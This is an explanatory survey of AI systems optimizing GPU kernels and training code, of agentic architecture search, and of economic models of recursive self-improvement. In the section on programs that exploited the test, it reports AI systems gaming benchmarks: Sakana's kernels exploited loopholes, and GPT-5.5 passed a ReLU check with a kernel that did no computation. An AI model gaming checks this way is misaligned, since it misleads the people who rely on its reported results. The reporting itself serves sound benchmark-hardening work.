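Most kernels run in a fraction of a second, so compiling the code is often the slowest part of a trial. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that compiling takes a minute or more per kernel. At one minute each, a machine could try 960 kernels in 16 hours, the time one training run took in the Tencent comparison of transformer modifications. To save trials, Lange and colleagues first have language models check the proposed kernels for errors, then compile only the four most promising of every eight. These checks were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error.

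Engineers can also time a kernel on the chip and at the matrix sizes they will use in production, so they don't have to extrapolate from a smaller model. But the result may not hold on another chip. In one test by Ouyang and colleagues, 36% of the kernels a model wrote beat the standard software on one NVIDIA GPU, and 47% did on another.

Kernel tests are less exact than tests of matrix multiplication methods. Timings vary with the chip's clock speed. A test can cover only a sample of inputs, and the test has to allow small differences from the expected output because rounding errors depend on the order of the additions.

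### AlphaEvolve's gains at Google

AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary search that found the 48-multiplication method, has improved code that Google uses in production. Novikov and colleagues report that it found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, Google's family of language models. The multiplication ran 23% faster than with expert-designed rules, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

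Amdahl's law explains why the second figure is so much smaller. If a part of a program takes a share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then

new time / old time = 1 − f + f / s

If a kernel takes a fraction f of the training time, making it 1.23 times as fast saves f × (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.19f, of that time. A saving of 1% means that the kernel took about 5% of the training time, so even if it had taken no time, training would have been only about 5% shorter. Making every part of the training program 23% faster would save 19%.

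A 1% saving can still be valuable. One percent of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 is about $5 million, by Epoch AI's rough figures. AlphaEvolve also changed low-level GPU instructions to speed up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. Engineers rarely edit these instructions by hand because compilers have already optimized them heavily.

Another program it found, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. By May 2025 Google had been using it for over a year. The rule isn't a kernel, but it applies to everything the data centers run, so even a small percentage saves a lot of computing.

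All these figures come from Google. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, found the production gains impressive but could not evaluate them in depth, partly because Google had published too little about them. He also asked how much human time, how many attempts and how much computation AlphaEvolve's results had taken, counting failed attempts. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how many other kernels AlphaEvolve failed to improve, or whether a 23% gain is typical.

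### KernelBench's first scores

KernelBench, a public benchmark from February 2025, tests language models on 250 tasks. In each task, a model receives a program written with the PyTorch library and has to write a faster one with the same output. A hundred tasks consist of a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, another hundred of a short sequence of operations, and fifty of a whole network. The benchmark compares the outputs on five random inputs and then times both programs. The score is

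fast_p = share of tasks with a correct program more than p times as fast as PyTorch

The table shows fast_1, the share of tasks on which a model's program was correct and ran faster than PyTorch by any margin. Each model had one attempt per task.

| Model | Single operations | Sequences | Whole networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% |
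| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% |

The baseline was PyTorch's default mode, which runs a separate kernel for each operation. For single operations, it often calls hard-to-beat kernels written by NVIDIA's experts, but sequences are easier to speed up because the default mode doesn't fuse their operations. PyTorch also has a compiler that fuses operations automatically, but its overhead can slow small programs down. R1 therefore beat the compiled version on 38% of the single operations, three times as often as it beat the default.

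More attempts helped on some tasks but not on others. DeepSeek V3's score on sequences rose from 4% to 37% with 100 independent attempts per task, but it produced no correct program for any of 34 kinds of convolution. Its chance of success per attempt was probably below 3% on most of those tasks, by the random-search formula.

When Ouyang and colleagues let models see error messages and timings and revise their programs, the best scores rose above those of first attempts, from 12% to 43%, from 36% to 72%, and from 12% to 18%. A failed kernel therefore often gives some indication of what to change, which hill-climbing needs, although the gain was small for whole networks, the last of the three.

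### Programs that exploited the test

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle bug in the code. In a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana then apologized and admitted that its system had exploited weaknesses in the test.

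Lange and colleagues at Sakana later measured how much such exploits inflate results. Their improved system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times over PyTorch on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times after they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times.

Many of the loopholes came from the tasks themselves. METR had found about 40 flawed tasks, including some whose outputs hardly changed with the input. Zhang and colleagues identified three in which the correct output is always zero. A program that writes zeros without calculating anything would pass every correctness test on these three tasks and run extremely fast.

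Searches that keep the fastest program are especially vulnerable to such flaws. A program that skips the work will run faster than any program that does it, so the search will favor it even if only one candidate in a thousand exploits the test by accident. Fast feedback helps the search find loopholes as quickly as good kernels.

Later benchmarks tried to close the loopholes in several ways:

- Lange and colleagues' own benchmark, robust-kbench, varies the inputs and starting weights, times each kernel with several tools, and also tests the calculation of gradients. On its tasks, their system still produced kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as default PyTorch, with smaller gains for gradients.
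- *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a version of KernelBench that allows errors of only 10^−4 instead of 10^−2 and times each program 128 times instead of 10.
- *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a check of Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 tasks, the researchers went down the list from the fastest kernel and rejected any that exploited the test or merely called PyTorch.

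### The verified results of 2026

KernelBench-Verified, which Zhang and colleagues released in July 2026, changes both the baseline and the correctness test. It runs PyTorch with TF32 switched on, which takes one line of code and makes the baseline more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks. Each program must also give correct results on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

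Negative inputs matter when testing a ReLU kernel because ReLU changes only negative numbers. The original inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so GPT-5.5 passed the original test with a kernel that returned any array of the test's size unchanged, with a 374-fold speed-up.

Zhang and colleagues gave seven models five attempts per task and kept the fastest correct program. The table shows three of the models. The first four columns give average speed relative to PyTorch, so a value below 1 means the programs were slower than PyTorch on average. The averages leave out tasks that a model failed.

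| Model | Single operations | Sequences | Whole networks | All tasks | Tasks on which it beat PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 42% |

Under the new rules, no model matched PyTorch's average speed at any level. Under the old rules, GPT-5.5 had averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. Switching on TF32, a chip feature that the old baseline had left off, was enough to lower GPT-5.5's result on sequences from 1.67 to 0.88, so much of the apparent speed-up came from using that feature.

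Kernels with an average speedup below 1 can still be useful, because an engineer can keep PyTorch's version wherever the new one is slower. GPT-5.5's kernels would then speed up about half of the tasks and slow down none. But for single operations, most of its successes were memory-bound steps such as activation functions and normalization. If those steps take a small share of a network's running time, speeding them up can only slightly reduce the total (Amdahl's law). In addition, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch did.

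Models did better in 16-bit arithmetic, where PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5's 16-bit kernels for sequences of operations averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed, mostly because they fused the operations. The comparison was again with PyTorch's default mode rather than its compiler, which also fuses operations. Zhang and colleagues expect the compiler would have been harder to beat on sequences and whole networks.

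A full search could probably achieve higher scores than these. The models saw no error messages or timings between attempts, and such feedback had doubled the best score on sequences in the original KernelBench study. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models in May 2026, before the release of several stronger ones. Even so, GPT-5.5 found a correct program for 98% of the tasks in five attempts. In the first KernelBench tests, the reasoning models had failed on up to 55% of the tasks, with one attempt per task.

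### A 52-fold speed-up of training code

The largest recent figure comes from a task that Anthropic gives to each new model, described in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It can rewrite, run and time the code any number of times. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped up the starting code by about 3 times on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

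The article gives no further details of the starting code, but the result implies that it was far from optimal. By Amdahl's law, a 52-fold speed-up requires that the improved parts took at least 98% (1 − 1/52) of the original running time. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the 52-fold figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up.

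Production code leaves much less room for speedups. If a training system already uses 40% of its chips' peak arithmetic throughput, no rewrite can make it more than 2.5 times as fast unless it reduces the number of operations or uses a faster kind of arithmetic. Experts have usually fixed the slowest parts already, so the remaining time is spread over many kernels that each take a small share, like the one AlphaEvolve improved for Gemini.

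The comparison between models is more informative because the code and the checks stayed the same. On a logarithmic scale, Mythos Preview got about 3.6 times as far as Opus 4 and 2.9 times as far as the researcher would in four to eight hours. This suggests models have become much better at finding a long series of improvements when each one is quick to test. The comparison doesn't show how far a person would get with several weeks instead of one day. The results are Anthropic's own, and a gap in the correctness checks could have inflated them, as one did on KernelBench.

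Amdahl's law applies to engineers' time as well as chip time. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. But at Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code, human review has become a new bottleneck.

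## Do AI agents search better than simple methods?

AI agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and read the results, can also search for better architectures and training recipes. An agent proposes a change, trains a network with it and uses the score to decide what to try next. Agents have found improvements this way. But when researchers gave agents and ordinary tuning programs the same training time on the same task, the best agent only tied with the best tuning program.

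### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which lets an agent do hill-climbing on training code:

1. The agent reads the code and the results of earlier trials, then edits the code.
2. The computer trains a small language model with the edited code for five minutes.
3. It measures the loss on text held back from training.
4. If the loss is the lowest so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

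The agent may change the architecture, the optimizer, the model's size or anything else in the training file. Training runs for a fixed time rather than a fixed number of steps, so faster code also tends to lower the loss by letting the model train on more text.

Karpathy reported that about 700 trials yielded about 20 changes worth keeping. Together, these changes cut the time a larger model needed to reach GPT-2's quality from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a speed-up of 1.12 times, or an average of about 0.6% per change.

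Gains this small are hard to tell from luck. Even if none of the 700 changes had any effect, trial number n would still beat the starting point and all earlier trials with probability 1/(n + 1). The expected number of lucky records is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

The test on the larger model guards against lucky scores on the small one, since luck wouldn't make a different model train faster. It shows that the 20 changes help when combined, but not how many of them matter. It also doesn't show that the agent searched well. Karpathy reported no controlled comparison, so random search or a standard tuning program might have found as much improvement in 700 trials.

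### Classical tuners on the same task

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for tuning 14 settings from the autoresearch training file, including the number of layers, four learning rates and the batch size. Each method got 24 hours of training time on one GPU, with three random seeds. Every trial trained a model with about 50 million weights for five minutes.

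Four of the nine methods are classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC. TPE compares the settings of good trials with those of the rest and proposes settings more typical of the good ones. CMA-ES draws settings from a normal distribution, which it shifts and reshapes towards better results. SMAC predicts scores with a collection of decision trees. Four other methods rely on a language model, and the ninth, Centaur, combines a language model with CMA-ES.

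The table shows a selection. Loss is in bits per byte of text, so lower is better, and the starting settings gave about 0.991.

| Method | What it could change | Best loss, average of three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
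| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any training code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any training code | 0.9826 | 0.0004 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

With only the 14 settings to change, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC clearly beat the agent, which did worse than random search because it hardly moved. If each setting's range has length 1, its successive proposals were on average 0.057 apart, compared with 0.413 for TPE. It was hill-climbing in steps too small to get anywhere. (Ferreira and colleagues tried this version only with small and mid-sized open models.)

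Agents did better when they could edit the code. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that this narrows but doesn't close the gap to the classical methods. But with Opus 4.6, the gap to TPE is 0.0002, about a tenth of its standard error, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. That is still an unimpressive result for the agent, which could change far more than TPE could. The 24 hours also didn't include the time the language model took to write its proposals.

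Centaur with Opus 4.6 had the lowest loss of all, but its lead over TPE is about 2.2 standard errors with three runs each, which is suggestive but not conclusive. In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial, and in 30% of trials the language model receives the proposal and the state of the search and may replace the settings. The language model added information that CMA-ES would have to learn from scores, such as that powers of two are good batch sizes for a GPU.

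The language model's proposals were not individually better than the others, though. In a run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the model made 32% of the proposals but only 25% of those that set a new record. When Qwen3.5-27B handled 80% of the trials, the loss rose to 0.9902, close to its starting value.

These results come from one small task, and the agents had no tools for looking up papers or documentation. Opus 4.6 was considerably better at editing code than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer models may well overtake TPE.

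### How much comes from architecture

TPE can tune numerical settings but can't invent a new kind of layer. Agents therefore have more to offer if their gains come from architecture. The share of their gains that does seems to depend on how good the starting design is.

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents different specialties, such as architecture, optimization or data, and let them improve three public training recipes. The agents ran 1,197 trials without human help and kept 45 changes, or 3.8%, a rate close to Karpathy's. Only 13.1% of the trials were officially about architecture, although other specialists sometimes rewrote parts of the network too.

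On CIFAR-10, the agents cut training time by 4.59%, mainly by shortening the schedule, adjusting learning rates and running fewer checks during training. In Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge to build the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, they reduced the loss by 0.81% with small architectural changes and other refinements.

The largest gain was on NanoChat, where the agents had to train a small language model within a fixed time. The model's benchmark score rose by 38.7%, from 0.1618 to 0.2244. An agent noticed that the pattern of short-range and long-range attention made the chip use slow code, so it switched every layer to a pattern that could use a faster kernel. Later trials used the time saved to train on more text, raising the target ratio of tokens to weights from 12 to 130.

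One of these increases in training text accounted for 0.0334 of the total gain of 0.0626, while a small component added to the network's output at the end accounted for 0.0003. A faster attention kernel could hardly have allowed 11 times as much text by itself, so the starting recipe had probably left much of its time unused. A simple tuner might have found most of this gain once someone had replaced the slow attention code.

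Li (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, after analyzing 10,469 experiments in which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for ways to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Architecture explained 94% of the variance in scores, and settings within an architecture explained the rest. But the 94% depends on which experiments the agents chose to run, and it fell to 50% when Li took the same number of experiments from each architecture.

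Most of the effect also came from choosing among six ready-made networks that turn video frames into numbers. With the best of these, V-JEPA 2, the choice of network trained on top explained only 3.5%. Random search would find the best of the six quickly, since 20 draws miss it only 2.6% of the time.

When Li compared the agents with random search, the agents had reached an average precision of 0.985 (1 is perfect) after 50 trials, and random search had reached 0.965. After 100 trials, the agents were still at 0.985 and random search was at 0.975. The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because Li started counting their trials only after fixing the last of several bugs, when they had already run more than 7,000 experiments. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.9245 as the best score, which doesn't fit these figures.

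Because of bugs, the software scored 8,730 experiments on contaminated data and silently ignored two settings that agents tried to change. People had to find these bugs, and as they fixed them, the best score rose in jumps from 0.848 to 0.9245.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* separates the effect of architecture from that of training settings more cleanly. For each of six tasks, it compares two searches of 160 trials. In the first, a language model could change only the training recipe for the first network it had proposed. In the second, the model could change both the architecture and the recipe. The table gives test errors, so lower is better.

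| Task | First network | Recipe tuned | Architecture and recipe searched | Recipe's gain as a share of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images on a sphere | 77.3% | 68.4% | 45.1% | 28% |
| Tiled pictures | 69.6% | 57.2% | 11.2% | 21% |
| Outcomes of chess games | 44.6% | 40.9% | 33.8% | 34% |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals | 13.8% | 10.3% | 8.4% | 64% |
| Fluid flow (relative error) | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 18% |
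| Recognizing languages | 0.32% | 0.27% | 0.85% | – |

On four of the six tasks, tuning the recipe achieved about a third of the joint gain or less. Architecture probably mattered more here than on NanoChat because these tasks are unusual and their first networks were rough guesses, whereas NanoChat starts from a well-refined transformer.

The language model was most useful for deciding what to search, a job that human experts did for the early architecture searches. Once it had listed alternatives for each part of a good network, random search and evolution did about equally well at combining them, each winning on three tasks. On the tiled pictures, 160 random draws from these alternatives reached an error of 11.3%, while 1,000 random draws from einspace, the grammar-based space from 2024, reached only 69.1%.

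The language model's proposals stopped improving fairly early, and a conventional search over combinations of parts then often found better networks. Across ten runs with different seeds, this second stage gave a statistically significant improvement on three of the six tasks.

### ASI-Arch's 105 designs

The boldest claim for agents as designers comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites their paper under an earlier title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. Their system, ASI-Arch, looked for improvements on DeltaNet, a forerunner of Gated DeltaNet without the fading memory. Language models wrote each new design, fixed its errors and analyzed its results, with notes from about 100 research papers to draw on. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours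 and narrowed the candidates in stages:

- ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments, using models with 20 million weights.
- Of these designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks.
- The researchers retrained about 150 of them with 340 million weights, and counted 105 as state of the art.
- They trained five of the 105 with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens.

ASI-Arch made each new design by modifying one of the ten best so far. Once a design is well ahead of DeltaNet, most designs derived from it will be too. The 76% success rate in the first round is therefore much less surprising than it would be for independent ideas, since only 15 of 51 published transformer variants beat the baseline in the 2021 comparison.

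The number 105 is therefore a poor measure of how many separate discoveries there were. Xu and colleagues point out that the count grew almost in a straight line with the number of experiments, and infer that more computation reliably brings more discoveries. But the count would also keep growing if the search kept producing variants of one good design.

The tests at 1.3 billion weights are more informative. The table shows average accuracy on the eight benchmarks used to guide the search, six new ones, and all 14.

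| Design | Benchmarks used in the search | New benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76% | 44.74% | 51.04% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09% | 44.28% | 50.46% |
| Mamba-2 | 56.47% | 44.61% | 51.38% |
| ASI-Arch, average of five designs | 56.53% | 45.03% | 51.60% |
| ASI-Arch, best design | 57.28% | 44.99% | 52.01% |

The best design leads DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba-2's lead of 0.34. In the Tencent comparison, which used models of about the same size and a similar number of benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.208 points. If the noise is the same here and each score comes from one run, the difference between two designs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.208 ≈ 0.29. The best design's lead is then 3.3 standard deviations and probably real, although picking the best of five inflates it. Mamba-2's lead is only 1.2 standard deviations, so the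 threefold ratio is unreliable. The weakest of the five designs leads DeltaNet by 0.07 points.

The noise may well be larger than that. Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet, and 0.47 of those points come from one benchmark of yes-or-no questions, where it was 6.6 points lower.

The five designs' lead over DeltaNet also shrank by more than half, from 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search to 0.29 on new ones. This suggests that part of the lead came from selecting designs on the search benchmarks. Xu and colleagues take the remaining lead as evidence against overfitting, but 0.29 points could easily be noise.

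Extra computation may explain some of the rest. The winning designs send information along several parallel paths and mix them with learned gates. The system stopped a trial only if it trained less than half as fast as DeltaNet.

There is little evidence of replication. Xu and colleagues ran their own system twice more, with 120 results each time, and its scores improved in much the same way. This shows that the search process is repeatable, but it doesn't test whether the 105 designs are better. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 architectures, so it seems to describe the original run rather than an independent one.

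*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search under stricter conditions. Sixteen GPT-6 Astra agents, with different scientific backgrounds in their instructions, had 80 attempts to improve on Gated DeltaNet-2 at 150 million weights. Each training step could take at most 1.2 times as long as Gated DeltaNet-2's, and designs that needed more computation were trained on less text to keep total computation equal. The best design adds a second, simpler memory whose contribution doesn't depend on the current query. At 1.3 billion weights, it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every test category.

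This took 22 times fewer attempts than ASI-Arch, though with a much newer language model and larger trials. A simple formula decided which agent got the next attempt:

priority = average past reward + c × √(log N / n)

Here n is the number of attempts the agent has had, N is the total for the team, and recent attempts count for more. The constant c sets how strongly the formula favors agents that have had few attempts. When Liu and colleagues chose agents uniformly instead, the search found weaker designs in the same number of attempts. Like Centaur, the system left part of the decision to a classical rule. The experiments compare ways of organizing agents, so they don't show how random search would have done.

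### Learning from earlier trials

In 2025, agents often failed to learn from what they had already tried. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* has 19 tasks, each built from two successive human records in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent gets the code of the older record and tries to match the newer one. Its score is

share recovered = (older record − agent's time) / (older record − newer record)

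Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of an improvement on average. With pseudocode, a description and a short paper explaining the improvement, the best agent recovered 46%. When that agent had to build on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

Making many independent attempts and keeping the fastest generally worked as well as improving on earlier attempts, at least when the agents had no hints or one kind of hint. So the agents were doing little more than searching their own ideas at random. They used models from early 2025, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An automated system has since reportedly beaten the human record.

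Ning and colleagues' results suggest that newer agents do learn from earlier trials. On Parameter Golf, they gave several teams of agents 200 trials each, starting from a loss of 1.0810. Ten specialists who could read the record of all earlier trials improved the loss 16 times and reached 1.0731. Without that record, the same specialists improved it three times and reached 1.0774.

Much of the difference came from having a record of what had failed. Without it, 61.5% of trials exceeded the evaluation time limit, compared with 19% with it. Ten identical agents that shared a record reached 1.0745, and a single agent reached 1.0754. Each figure comes from one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

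### Better proposals or more trials?

Agents run more trials than human researchers, but this gives them no advantage over simple methods, since TPE also runs day and night. Ning and colleagues' ten specialists completed about 18 trials an hour without anyone choosing or repairing them. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, random search, TPE and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 each completed between 250 and 290 successful trials per run, and they differed almost entirely in what they proposed.

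For numerical settings, the agents' proposals were no better than TPE's and sometimes much worse. But agents can make changes nobody listed in advance, such as replacing the slow attention code in NanoChat. Simple methods can't do this well, because random edits to a long program mostly break it. TPE and random search need someone to write down the options first, and the experiments with slotted networks show that a language model can now do this well enough for random search to succeed.

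There is less evidence that agents propose new kinds of architecture. Ning and colleagues found that their agents combined and adapted known techniques but produced nothing as original as the transformer. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the ideas in ASI-Arch's designs, and it attributed about half of those ideas to the research papers in the system's notes.

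## Do improvements become harder to find?

Improvements can become harder to find even when the landscape stays smooth, because fewer of them remain. Suppose the starting design in the earlier example of thirty independent yes-or-no choices has 15 of them right. Flipping one choice at random then has a 15 in 30 chance of improving the design, so the first improvement takes two trials on average. When only one wrong choice remains, the chance is 1 in 30 and the improvement takes 30 trials on average. Progress slows even more if the largest improvements are also the easiest to spot.

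### The best of many draws

Random search shows the slowdown most clearly. The 214 random designs that Yang and colleagues trained averaged 97.03% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the expected best score depends on the number of draws as follows:

| Random designs trained | Expected best accuracy | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
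| 214 | 97.66% | – |
| 2,140 | 97.82% | 0.16 |
| 21,400 | 97.95% | 0.13 |
| 214,000 | 98.07% | 0.12 |

The actual best of the 214 was 97.56%, which is within the normal range of chance variation for this prediction. Each tenfold increase in the number of training runs adds less than the one before. Random seeds account for roughly a quarter of the variance in these scores, so about a quarter of each gain would disappear if someone retrained the best network.

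New records become rarer as draws accumulate, whatever the distribution, as with the lucky records in Karpathy's autoresearch trials. Going from 214 draws to 2,140 should produce about 2.3 new records (the natural logarithm of 10). The distribution affects only how large the records are.

### When more effort keeps progress steady

The economist Samuel Kortum pointed out in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) that research employment in the United States had grown sixfold in four decades, yet patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In his model of technological change, researchers sample possible production techniques at random, and a new technique is a breakthrough only if it beats the best one known. Breakthroughs become rarer as technology advances, so a constant rate of progress takes more and more researchers.

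Whether growing effort is enough depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good techniques become rare. In a Pareto distribution they become rare slowly. The chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−k), so the best of n draws grows roughly as n^(1/k). With k = 4, doubling the total number of draws raises the best result by about 19%, however many draws came before. Thinner tails give less:

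| Upper tail | Best of n draws | Progress if total draws double every year |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Grows as n^(1/k) | The same percentage every year |
| Exponential | Grows as log n | The same amount every year |
| Normal | Grows as √(log n) | A smaller amount every year |
| Hard upper limit | Approaches the limit | Fades out |

Kortum showed that exponential growth in this model requires a Pareto distribution, at least in the upper tail.

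The choice of measure can change which row applies. If a quantity has an exponential tail, then e raised to that quantity has a Pareto tail, so growth from the same search can look steady on one scale and slowing on another. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so its gains must eventually shrink, but the computation needed for a given accuracy may keep falling by a steady percentage. The model also describes random search better than hill-climbing, where each accepted change alters which designs the next trial can reach.

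### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this pattern in data on industries, products and firms. They divided growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell sharply in every area it covers. Its best-known example is the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has halved more than four times. Chips kept improving because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

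The evidence for the US economy as a whole is weaker. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15%. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalyzed these figures and could not reject the hypothesis that research input had no effect on productivity. The two series rise together so closely that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the effects. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also questions the benchmark, since ideas are getting harder to find only if one should expect a constant percentage gain per researcher.

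### Measuring the returns to research

Economists often summarize diminishing returns in one number, r, the number of times output doubles when total research input doubles. It comes from a formula by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of a technology, I is the current research input and θ is a constant. A larger β makes further gains harder more quickly as A rises. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. When λ = 1, the equation implies that A is proportional, in the long run, to total past research raised to the power 1/β, so r = 1/β. In general, r = λ/β.

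For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies that r is about 0.32. Doubling all the research ever done would then raise productivity by 25%. Erdil and colleagues' estimates for software are much higher:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
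| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimization under constraints), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

These estimates rest on very little data. Each field has one figure for its overall progress, and research input is a count of people who published on the subject. Erdil and colleagues derived the figure for SAT solvers from the usual two-year doubling time for chips and a study's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. They warn that a count of researchers misses the growing computation available for experiments. If that computation produced some of the gains, r is too high as a measure of what researchers alone achieve.

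The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency and daily counts of tests. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A common shortcut, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of tests, would have given 2.4. They estimated λ at 0.39, so doubling the number of daily tests would make progress about 31% faster.

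### If AI systems do the research

The value r = 1 becomes a threshold if AI systems can replace human researchers. Suppose they do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Algorithms that are twice as efficient then allow twice as many AI researchers to run, so I is proportional to A and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. If λ is 1 and r is 1.44, the computer-vision estimate, each doubling of efficiency would take about 19% less time than the one before. If r were 0.83 instead, each doubling would take about 15% longer.

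Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this kind of estimate to AI research in a 2025 report for Forethought. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite their report and Erdil and colleagues' survey for the conclusion that past progress in algorithms would not have sped up by itself if the number of researchers had stayed fixed. Any acceleration would have to come from better AI doing more of the research.

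The estimates leave open whether r is high enough for that. Three of the four software intervals range from below 1 to above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) see a substantial chance that r exceeds 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But they consider the data weak and the models misspecified, and would rather run experiments than refine the estimates.

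### Can researchers replace computation?

The threshold also assumes that more researchers can make up for a fixed amount of computation. Researchers have to test architectures and training recipes, and a million AI researchers sharing one cluster would spend most of their time waiting to use it. But better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, expressed the disagreement as a single number, the elasticity of substitution σ. They combined research computation K and labor L into an overall research effort:

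F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant γ is the weight on computation. Suppose the two weights are equal, computation K stays at 1 and labor L rises from 1 to 100. With σ = 2, research effort rises 30-fold. With σ = 0.5, it would not double however much labor was added. When σ is below 1, AI researchers can therefore set off an explosion only if ideas get easier to find so quickly that a fixed human staff could have set one off too. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

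They estimated σ from what AI companies bought when prices changed. Computation became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded to each 1% change in relative prices by raising computation per employee by more than 1%, then σ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and obtained opposite answers from two versions of the model:

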